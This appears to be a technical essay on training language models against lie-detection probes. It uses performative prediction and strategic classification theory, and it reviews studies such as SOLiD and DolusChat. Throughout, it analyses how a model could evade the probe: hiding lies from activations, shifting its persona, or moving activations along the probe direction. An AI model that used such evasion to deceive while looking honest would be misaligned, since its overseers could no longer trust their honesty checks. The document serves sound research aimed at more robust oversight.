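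Steering the model toward lower performative risk would be a strange use of a truth probe, because that risk measures the probe's errors, not the model's honesty. A model that lies in every response is as easy to classify as one that never lies. A developer who wants an honest model therefore has little reason to regret missing the performative optimum.

### When refitting converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs three assumptions:

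- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ for any two models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one must move the data points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth. Moving a data point by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta d$, and the same holds for moving the parameters. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which often has the same symbol.)
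- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters. In every direction, it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and refitting approaches it from any starting point:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

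The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any point the average gradients on the two sets of data differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The model that best fits the first set has zero average gradient on that set, so its average gradient on the second set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the model that best fits the second set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. (The full proof also handles minima on the boundary of the parameter space.) Refitting therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this factor is below 1, refitting is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one model is unchanged by refitting.

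Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, so that the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.5, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, that factor is 2, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks.

Refitting may still converge in such a case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants adjust their credit records in response to its model. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong. The condition $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$ held only at $\varepsilon=0.01$. But no weaker condition of this form would guarantee convergence, because dropping any one assumption allows counterexamples. In one, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who starts with 1 sees the outcome 0,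 switches to 0, sees the outcome 1, and alternates forever. No stable point exists, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can flip the outcome.

Better algorithms don't remove the barrier either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which computer scientists consider intractable. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

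### Applying the theory to truth probes

Perdomo and colleagues had lenders and forecasters in mind, so applying their theorem to truth probes is an extrapolation. Let $\theta$ be the probe's weights and constant, and let $\ell$ be the log loss used to fit the probe. Each data point is a response's activations plus a label that marks the response as true or false (or, for a deception probe, as honest or a lie). $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is then the distribution of data points after the developer has trained the model against probe $\theta$. In one round, the developer trains the model against the current probe, collects and labels new responses, and refits the probe.

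The map covers changes in the labels, when the model lies less, and changes in the activations, when its lies look different to the probe. The theorem needs only a limit on their combined size. (Strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, separates the two.)

**Strong convexity** is the easiest assumption to satisfy. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that log loss is not strongly convex on its own. This matters in practice because, with thousands of activation entries and a few hundred examples, some linear probe will usually separate the two classes perfectly. Doubling that probe's weights always lowers the loss further, so no best probe exists. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ solves this. The penalty is generally not enough for a neural network probe, because the loss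 isn't convex in the network's parameters.

**Smoothness** holds too, but with a much larger $\beta$ than in the example. Changing a response's label from honest to lie changes the gradient of the log loss by the activation vector. If that vector has 4,000 entries of typical size 1, its length is about 63, so $\beta$ is at least 63 when a changed label counts as a distance of 1. With $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0016. Dividing the activations by 63 doesn't help, because an equivalent probe needs larger weights and a weaker penalty, and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ stays the same. The developer can raise $\gamma$, but a heavy penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, so the probe gives nearly the same score to every response.

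**Sensitivity** is the most doubtful assumption, because when the KL penalty is weak, a small change in the reward can cause a large change in what the trained model does. Suppose a refitted probe raises the reward for one of two equally likely responses by 0.1. After training to the optimum, the model gives that response 52.5% of the time if the KL penalty has weight 1, but 99.995% of the time if it has weight 0.01. Without a penalty, the model would always give whichever response scores higher, so a tiny change in the probe could reverse its behaviour, as in the example of the alternating forecasts.

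So a strong KL penalty makes the theorem's condition easier to meet, at least when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. When the probe reads the model being trained, the penalty does not limit how far the activations move.

Nobody appears to have measured $\varepsilon$ for a language model. A developer could estimate it by training two copies of a model against slightly different probes and dividing the distance between the resulting data by the distance between the probes. But $\varepsilon$ has to cover every pair of probes, so each estimate is only a lower bound. Large estimates would show that the condition fails, but no set of small ones could prove that it holds.

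The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution, not just a sample. In the version for finite samples, the number of examples needed per round grows as $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable error and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is about $10^{23}$ examples, and activations have thousands of dimensions. A developer may need less data than the proof requires, but the guarantee is of no practical use for a probe.

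*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares two retraining schedules, deploying a new model after every update and collecting more data between deployments. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, frequent deployment works particularly well when performative effects are weak, but collecting more data first converges faster when they are strong. If a small change in the probe strongly affects the language model, this favours refitting the probe less often, with more data each time.

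### A trained model carries its history

The theory assumes that deploying the same probe at two different times produces the same data distribution. Language model training normally violates this assumption, because each round starts from the weights that the last round produced. A model that has learned to evade three earlier probes may respond to the fourth quite differently from a model that has never been trained against one.

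Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to this case. In their version, the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data, and $\varepsilon$ limits the influence of each. Refitting converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

In one example with squared loss, the original theorem would guarantee convergence for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. With history, each refit multiplies the distance between successive models by $2\varepsilon$, so refitting diverges at $\varepsilon=0.6$.

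With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls only from 0.1 to about 0.09, but $\varepsilon$ must now also bound how much of an earlier difference between models remains after a round. If two models differ at the start of a round and 90% of the difference is still there at the end, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.9. To meet the condition, each round would have to remove about 91% of any earlier difference, whereas fine-tuning usually makes small changes to the weights and leaves most of a model as it was. Refitting can still converge when the condition fails, as it does in an example from Brown and colleagues. They also acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed response rule exists or how sensitive it is.

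They also analyse a slower procedure, in which the developer keeps deploying the same classifier until the data stop changing and only then refits. For a probe, this would mean training the language model to convergence in every round. The developer could instead restart each round from the original model, so that the same probe always produces the same data, apart from random variation between training runs.

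In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the latest one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two texts people prefer, and a language model is trained to score well on it. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds, refitting a small reward model before each and using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. When they restarted each time and kept all the earlier preference data, the gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed from round to round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

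When training continued from the latest model instead, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the large reward model did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This was partly because prolonged training had made the model's outputs less varied, which left later rounds little variety to learn from. The experiment did not involve probes, but it suggests that earlier rounds can cause refitting to fail even when the new reward model is better than the old one.

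### A stable probe can be useless

Suppose training has made lies and honest responses produce the same activations, and half of the responses are lies. The best probe then gives every response a probability of 0.5 of being a lie, for a log loss of $\ln 2=0.693$. Refitting returns the same constant probe. Further training against it has no effect on honesty, since every response gets the same score. So the probe is performatively stable, although its AUROC is 0.5 and the model lies as often as before.

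A developer can get stuck at this point only if each round of training continues from the previous round's model. Suppose instead that each round restarts from the original model, whose lies a linear probe can detect, and that one round of training against a working probe is enough to hide them. The next refit then produces a constant probe. Training against a constant probe doesn't reward hiding lies, so the refit after that finds the truth direction again. The probe alternates between working and useless, like the forecaster who alternates between 1 and 0.

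In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's test for stability, the developer collects data under current conditions and fits a new model to them. The model in use passes if the new one does no better. The constant probe passes this test. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. A probe that labels everything honest also passes if the language model has stopped lying, so the developer needs labels from a source other than the probe to tell whether it has.

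The log loss alone can also mislead. If lies and honest responses have the same activations but only 10% of responses are lies, the best constant probe has a log loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 when half are lies, and its AUROC is still 0.5. A log loss that falls across rounds of refitting may therefore reflect a falling lie rate rather than a better probe.

Theorems about the distance between stable and optimal models don't rule this out. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound allows a large distance, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which a stable model has the highest possible performative risk. Even a small distance means only that few probes would do much better once the model is trained against them. If the model can hide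 its lies from any linear probe, the optimal probe may be nearly as uninformative as the stable one.

### Guarantees without a limit on sensitivity

Two results from 2026 remove the requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small. One, by Farina and Perdomo, relies on no-regret learners. A learner's regret is its total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if such a learner runs for $T$ rounds, and the developer then picks one of its $T$ models at random for each prediction, this mixture is stable to within the average regret. This means that no single model would have done better by more than that amount on the data that the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution map, which may even be discontinuous.

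In the example of the alternating forecasts, if the forecaster refits on all past outcomes and not just the latest one, each new forecast is the average of the zeros and ones so far. The forecasts approach ½, which is also the performative optimum here.

The equivalent for a truth probe is to keep the labelled responses from every round and refit on all of them. In the cycle described above, the pool would always contain some lies that the model had not hidden, so each refit would still train the probe to detect them. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that, for text reward models, keeping all the earlier data worked better than using only the latest round or a sample from each round.

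For a strongly convex loss whose gradients have norm at most $g$, the guarantee is that after $T$ rounds the mixture is stable to within $\frac{g^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\ln T+1}{T}$. With $g=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, getting this bound below 0.05 takes about 770 rounds, and gradients as long as a typical activation vector would require far more. That is impractical if every round is a separate training run. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers give a method that finds stable mixtures in fewer deployments.

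A developer who updates the probe throughout a single training run gets thousands of rounds with little compute, but the data depend on all the earlier probes. Farina and Perdomo also have a theorem for this case, which guarantees that the sequence of probes does about as well, on average, as the best fixed probe would have done on the same data. If the model's lies are so hard to detect that no fixed probe beats chance, a sequence of probes that does no better than chance still meets this guarantee.

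Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what refitting converges to. In his model, the average outcome for features $x$ is $a\,s(x)+c\,h(x)$, where $h$ is the deployed predictor, $c$ the strength of its feedback, and $s$ a stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the predictor. Refitting with squared loss and a penalty of weight $\delta$ on large predictions gives

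$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a\,s+c\,f_t}{1+\delta},\qquad f_\infty=\frac{a}{1+\delta-c}\,s$$

and converges whenever $|c|<1+\delta$. However strong the feedback, the developer can choose a penalty large enough to ensure this, and the limit is always proportional to the stable signal. In Hardt's example, clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated refitting still ends up ranking items by quality. It does so slowly, since with $c=0.9$ and no penalty it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error tenfold.

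For a truth probe, $s$ would be the link between activations and lying that remains whichever probe the developer uses. The feedback is probably negative, because training removes the lies that the probe flags and leaves those that it scores as honest. With $c=-2$ and no penalty, refitting overshoots further each round. With a penalty of $\delta=2$, it settles on scores of $a\,s/5$. These are smaller than the original signal but rank responses in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

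This is the most encouraging result in the theory for anyone who wants to train against a probe, but it depends on conditions that a language model may not meet. The feedback must be equally strong for all responses. If some lies are easier to hide than others, $c$ varies with $x$, and the limit no longer ranks responses by the signal. For example, with $a=1$ and $\delta=3$, two responses that both have a signal of 1 get different final scores: 0.25 if there is no feedback and 0.14 if $c=-3$. Hardt also assumes that deployment never makes any kind of input disappear, but a model might learn to avoid the activations that revealed its lies.

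Above all, some signal has to remain after training. If training can remove every trace of lying that a probe could read, $a$ is zero and the predictor shrinks to zero. In Hardt's version for log loss, a score of zero means a probability of 0.5 for every response, so this is again the useless constant probe.

Hardt's model also lets us estimate the feedback from three successive predictors, without waiting for convergence. In the coin example, the forecasts 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 differ by 0.04 and then by 0.008. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.2. Subtracting the feedback from the second forecast, $0.24-0.2\times0.2$, recovers the coin's own bias of 0.2. A developer could try the same with three successive probes, preferably by comparing their scores on a fixed set of activations rather than their weights. Wehner and Fritz's probes pointed in very different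 directions when fitted on different samples from the same model, and that noise could easily exceed the change caused by feedback.

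## Honest change or gaming: what strategic classification predicts

Unlike performative prediction, strategic classification distinguishes between a model that lies less and one that hides its lies better, because it describes how those being classified respond. It assumes that they pursue a better result in whatever way takes the least effort.

### The original game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features $x$, sees the classifier, and may change the features to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The best response is

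$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big]$$

Being accepted instead of rejected raises a contestant's payoff by 2, while changing features lowers it. A contestant who would otherwise be rejected therefore makes whichever change leads to acceptance with the smallest reduction in payoff, if that reduction is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Jury tries to classify as many contestants as possible correctly, where the correct label depends on their original features.

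In their example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy many that no one reads. Suppose that each book costs 0.02, that parents will buy up to 99, and that the school wants children whose homes had at least 151 to begin with. If the school requires 151 books, children whose homes started with as few as 52 can get in. If it requires 250, only children whose homes started with at least 151 can get in, which is exactly the group the school wanted.

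Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost function is separable, meaning the cost of a change is an amount set by the end point minus an amount set by the starting point, as in the books example. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they simulated only a little gaming.

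A stricter threshold for a truth probe is the equivalent of requiring 250 books. The drawback is that homes with 151 books must now buy 99 more that nobody reads, and honest responses would have to look more honest to the probe than they normally do. The school only wants to sort children correctly, whereas a developer who trains against a probe wants the model to change. In the strategic classification game, Contestant can't change the correct label, so every change it makes is gaming.

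### When a response changes the label

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) lets the label change too. In its running example, a company screens applicants for engineering jobs partly by their open-source contributions, and applicants who know about the screening contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the screening has improved the applicants. If contributions only reflect skill that people already have, the applicants have raised their scores without getting better at the job. The company's historical data could look the same in both cases.

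With $Y$ for the label, the improvement that a classifier $f$ brings about is

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(X,f)}\big]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y_{X:=\Delta(X,f)}$ is the label a person would have after changing their features from $X$ to their best response. Miller and colleagues say that $f$ incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise. If $Y$ is 1 for an honest response and 0 for a lie, $I(f)$ is the rise in the honesty rate that training against the probe causes.

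The type of feature a classifier uses also affects whether it keeps working. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) separates causal features, which affect the label, from correlative ones, which are only correlated with it. When a classifier uses only correlative features, people's responses change the relation between features and labels, so the classifier becomes less accurate. When it uses only causal features, and these are independent of the label's unobserved causes, the responses change how common each set of features is but don't change that relation. On this account, a probe that used only causes of honesty would still be accurate on the trained model.

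A probe that doesn't read a cause may still make a model more honest, so a developer can't simply check whether it reads one. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature $X$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second feature $Z$. The classifier rewards only $Z$. Changing the two features by amounts $a=(a_X,a_Z)$ takes effort $\tfrac12a^{\top}Ca$, where $C$ is a positive definite matrix with determinant 1. The best response changes $X$ by $-C_{12}$, so the label also changes by $-C_{12}$ on average. If $C_{12}=-0.5$, raising both features together takes less effort than raising them separately, and the average label rises by 0.5. If $C_{12}=+0.5$, the average label falls by 0.5. A probe that detects only a symptom of lying could therefore promote honesty, as long as the easiest way to remove the symptom is to stop lying.

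Their main theorem shows that designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure takes data and a cost function and finds a classifier that incentivises improvement whenever one exists. We could use it to find which of two directly connected variables causes the other. We treat one variable as the label and choose a cost function that makes the other the only feature people can practically change. If the procedure finds a classifier, the feature causes the label. If it fails, the label causes the feature. Running it once for each connected pair reveals every direction of causation. The proof assumes that some intervention on each cause raises its effect on average. This can fail, for example when a cause makes its effect more variable without changing its average.

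Observational data generally can't establish these causal directions, so developers can't tell from a set of labelled honest and dishonest responses alone whether rewarding a probe will make a model honest. However, Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can answer causal questions. Developers are better placed to run such experiments than banks or schools, because they can train several copies of a model under different rewards or edit its activations directly.

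Refitting can serve as an experiment that shows which features really affect the label. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that gives weight to the make of car in which applicants' parents arrive, because expensive cars have correlated with success in the past. Families start renting expensive cars, the correlation weakens, and the next refit gives cars less weight. They proved that a learner who keeps refitting on all the data so far recovers the features that really affect the label. The proof requires a linear relation between features and label, a true label for every person after they respond, and enough people who invest in each feature. For a probe, this again requires independent labels. It could also take many rounds, because each person in their setup changes only one feature, and a language model with thousands of activation entries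 may have many features to exploit.

### Guarantees from 2026

An ordinary probe uses any feature that helps it separate lies from honest responses, whether or not the feature has any effect on honesty. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, proved what a classifier can gain by using only causes. They give the example of a bank that predicts loan repayment. Income may affect repayment, while education may predict it only because both reflect a person's socioeconomic background, which the bank doesn't observe. Their first theorem says that some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after people respond, under these conditions:

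- The causal features and the unobserved background together determine the outcome, with no further randomness.
- The underlying score is continuous in the causal features, and raising a given feature never helps some people and hurts others.
- Anyone whose outcome depends on their background can make a limited change to their causal features that guarantees a good outcome whatever their background.
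- The cost of a change is its length (in any $L_p$ norm), and people can afford changes of at least a certain size.

The classifier achieves this by accepting only people whose causal features guarantee a good outcome. Those who fall just short improve until they qualify. It also stays free of errors if people can later make larger changes. A classifier that uses spurious features lacks this guarantee, and in the simulations it did badly when people could make larger changes than it was built for.

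Their second theorem allows the outcome to be partly random and covers the classifier that is best on data from before anyone responded to it. If that classifier uses only causal features, its log loss after people respond is at most $H(U)+H(Y|X)$, the entropy of the unobserved background plus the uncertainty about the outcome once the features are known. If it also uses spurious features, its loss has no upper limit. To get this guarantee, the causal classifier gives up the information that spurious features carry about the background. Most truth probes lack the guarantee, because they are fitted on the model's existing responses and nothing restricts them to causal features.

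Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow the same change to be partly gaming and partly improvement, instead of sorting features into causes and correlates. They assume that the chance of a good label depends on the features only through a weighted sum with non-negative weights, and never falls as that sum rises. They also assume that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change, and that the relation between features and labels stays the same after people respond. People then change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort, and only by enough to reach the threshold.

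The paper compares two classifiers, one that ignores people's responses and one with a stricter threshold that treats every response as gaming. Under the paper's assumptions, the stricter classifier is at least as accurate as the first, even though some people do improve. With a single feature, the best threshold lies between the two. In a simulation using US census income data, 4,091 people changed their features to satisfy a standard classifier, and 1,330 of them improved. With a classifier that allowed for improvement, only 2,640 people changed their features, but 2,310 of them improved, and the error rate fell from 40.6% to 6.4%.

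This supports using a stricter threshold when a developer doesn't know how a model will respond. But the assumption of a fixed relation is doubtful for truth probes. It would mean that a response with honest-looking activations is as likely to be honest after training as before, which is false if the model games the probe.

### What it costs to pass a probe

None of these papers discusses truth probes, so this example is invented. A probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, and each response that passes earns a reward of 1. A model whose responses currently fail can pass by becoming honest, which subtracts $b$ from its reward, or by changing something unrelated to honesty, such as its wording, which subtracts $g$. The model does best with whichever change subtracts less, unless both subtract more than 1.

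| Cost of honesty, $b$ | Cost of gaming, $g$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Become honest |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Game the probe |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | Game the probe |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | Keep failing |

Making gaming harder promotes honesty only on prompts where honesty scores higher than a lie the probe catches. Suppose $b$ and $g$ vary independently and evenly between 0 and 2 from prompt to prompt. The model then becomes honest on 37.5% of prompts, games the probe on 37.5% and keeps telling lies that the probe catches on 25%. Adding 1 to every $g$ eliminates gaming but raises honesty only to 50%, because the model goes back to lies that the probe catches on two thirds of the prompts where it had gamed the probe.

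A KL penalty determines part of these costs. If the original model responds in a certain way with probability $p$, a model that always responds that way pays a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that on some set of prompts the original model tells lies that the probe catches 89% of the time, gives honest responses 10% of the time and tells lies that the probe misses 1% of the time. Suppose also that lies earn 0.5 more task reward than honest responses. Then

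$$b=0.5+\beta\ln 10,\qquad g=\beta\ln 100$$

With $\beta=0.5$, honesty lowers the training objective by 1.65 and gaming lowers it by 2.30. With $\beta=0.1$, the reductions are 0.73 for honesty and 0.46 for gaming. Gaming lowers the objective less than honesty does once $\beta$ falls below about 0.22. So a strong KL penalty favours honesty here, but only because the original model was ten times as likely to be honest as to tell a lie that the probe misses. If those two probabilities were swapped, gaming would lower the objective less at every $\beta$.

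A trained model can also mix its responses. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and its last three rows add safeguards.

| | $\beta$ | Honest | Lies the probes catch | Lies the probes miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| One probe | 0.5 | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| One probe | 0.2 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| One probe | 0.1 | 6% | 0.4% | 93% |
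| Second probe catches half of the missed lies | 0.1 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Second probe catches 99% of them | 0.1 | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| One probe and random audits | 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |

As the KL penalty weakens, honesty first rises and then collapses, but the share of responses that the probe flags keeps falling. The weakest penalty would therefore look best to anyone who checked only the flags.

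Adding a second probe that catches half of the lies the first one misses raises $g$ by only $\beta\ln 2$, or 0.07, because training shifts towards the half that both probes miss. A second probe that catches 99% of them raises $g$ by 0.46, which is enough to make training favour honesty over gaming. The number of lies that both probes miss therefore matters more than the accuracy of each probe alone.

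Random audits are harder to evade, because nothing in a response predicts whether the auditor will pick it. In the last row, a reliable auditor checks 5% of the responses that pass the probe, and the developer subtracts 10 from the reward of each lie the auditor finds. This lowers the reward for a lie that passes the probe by 0.5 on average, however the model words it. Góis and colleagues reach a related conclusion about borrowers, who benefit from a bank's stricter rules only if getting a loan they can't repay harms them enough later. A language model faces no later penalty for a lie that passes the probe unless the developer adds one.

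The example also depends on the frozen copy. If the probe reads the live model's activations instead, changing them without changing the text incurs no KL penalty. Then $g$ may be zero, in which case no value of $\beta$ gives honesty a smaller penalty than gaming.

### Where the analogy fails

Training does not compare $b$ with $g$. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever well-rewarded responses the model happens to produce, so it can fail to find an easy way of gaming the probe. Suppose only one response in 100,000 is a lie that the probe misses, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The optimum contains about twice as many of these missed lies as honest responses. But if their rate stays where it started, a training run that samples 50,000 responses has a 61% chance of never producing one. The model would then probably become more honest, because training never found the lies that the probe misses.

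When the penalty's gradient passes through the probe, training is likely to err the other way, toward gaming. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction lowers the score immediately, whereas becoming honest may take many coordinated changes, and the first few bring little reward. Training could therefore end in gaming even where honesty would have been easier overall.

Miller and colleagues' theorem holds even when people respond imperfectly, as long as everyone gets at least some fixed fraction of the best payoff available to them. A local search may not reach that fraction if it never finds a response that passes.

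Applicants for a loan or a job also adapt separately, each depending on how hard it is for them to change, while a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns an evasive phrase on prompts where gaming is easy, it may also use the phrase on prompts where honesty would have been easier. Honest habits can spread in the same way. The theory is more useful for identifying what training rewards than for predicting where a particular run will end up.

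### Do truth probes read a cause of the answer?

If a model's answers depend on the direction that a probe reads, changing that direction should change the answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When asked to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% at baseline. The truth probes' readings shifted with the persona, but removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%.

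Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The persona seems to affect the probe's reading and the answer largely separately, much as socioeconomic background affects both education and loan repayment. If so, a gradient penalty on the truth direction could change the reading and leave the answers almost unchanged, which would be an easy way to game the probe. Rewarding the model for the probe's reading might still work if the easiest way to change the reading were to change the persona, since the answers would then change too. The finding matters less for a probe on a frozen copy, where the developer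 needs to know whether text that the probe scores as honest is honest.

This is a preliminary result from a single blog post, published in November 2026. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a linear direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the activations, in a form that later layers can use, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores what it represents as true. A model that answers as a medieval scholar isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a deliberate lie might depend on the truth direction in a way that role-play doesn't.

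Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller shifts in probe readings when models played historical figures, so the two studies' results conflict on whether a persona changes what the probe detects. In both, though, answers changed a great deal for reasons that the truth direction doesn't explain. But Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the higher a statement's probe score, the more likely the persona models were to defend it when a user challenged them. A common cause could produce this correlation, but the truth direction may matter more for how firmly a model holds to an answer than for which answer it gives first.

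A model could also learn to game a probe by changing its persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that probes differ in effectiveness as a result. A reward based on a probe fitted on the default assistant might therefore favour a persona for which the probe works poorly.

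The link between activations and lying can weaken even when nobody trains against a probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, and all four did better on more capable models. But the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses) of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's analysis would predict a drop like this if the probes relied on correlates of lying that the new training had changed, but the drop may also reflect differences between prompted and trained lies.

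Before training anything, a developer can run a version of Ghosh's test by removing or strengthening the probe's direction in the activations and counting how often the model lies. If the lie rate hardly changes, the developer has little reason to expect that a gradient penalty on that direction will make the model honest.

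## Lie detectors that steer preference labels

The mildest way to train with a lie detector is to use it only to label the training data. The theory of gaming suggests that even this can go wrong, because the labels reward any lie the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave tested whether models trained on such labels become honest or learn to tell lies that evade the detector.

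Cundy and Gleave consider a developer whose cheap reviewers can't spot plausible lies and tend to prefer them to awkward truths, and whose expert reviewers can spot the lies but cost too much to check every response. In their method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD), the developer pays experts to label a few thousand responses, fits a lie detector to those labels, and then sends the experts only the responses that the detector flags.

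### How the detector sets the labels

Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each has a system prompt with several facts, a user's question, and two ready-made responses, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. This avoids most arguments about what the model believes, but it leaves out lies that contradict only what the model learned in training.

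They fitted the detector on 5% of the pairs. It is a logistic regression on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read at the middle layer and the last token, and its AUROC was 0.993. They varied the threshold to get different true positive rates, and used the detector to label 58,500 other pairs. A lie that the detector missed received a reward of 2, a truthful response 1, and a lie that it caught −1. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, turns these rewards into a choice between the two responses:

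$$P(\text{lie preferred})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 5% for caught lies. That is the formula's result for a gap of 3, the gap between a caught lie and a missed one, so it is probably a slip.)

No human reviewers took part, and every comparison was between a truth and a lie. Real preference data mostly compare better and worse honest responses, and DolusChat does not measure response quality. The rewards were also set on the assumption that cheap reviewers prefer lies. The experiments are therefore best read as a stress test in which the labels reward deception and only the detector counteracts it.

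### When lying should pay

Suppose the detector caught a fixed share $t$ of lies at random, whatever their wording. The average reward for lying would then be

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

Cundy and Gleave give an equivalent expression in an appendix but don't work out the break-even point. It implies that lying earns more on average than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if $t$ is below one third. With a true positive rate of 70%, lying would earn −0.1 on average, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should learn to be honest.

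When the lie detector's true positive rate is 70%, the truthful response gets the preferred label in about 70% of pairs. Lies would get it in most pairs only if the rate fell below about 38%.

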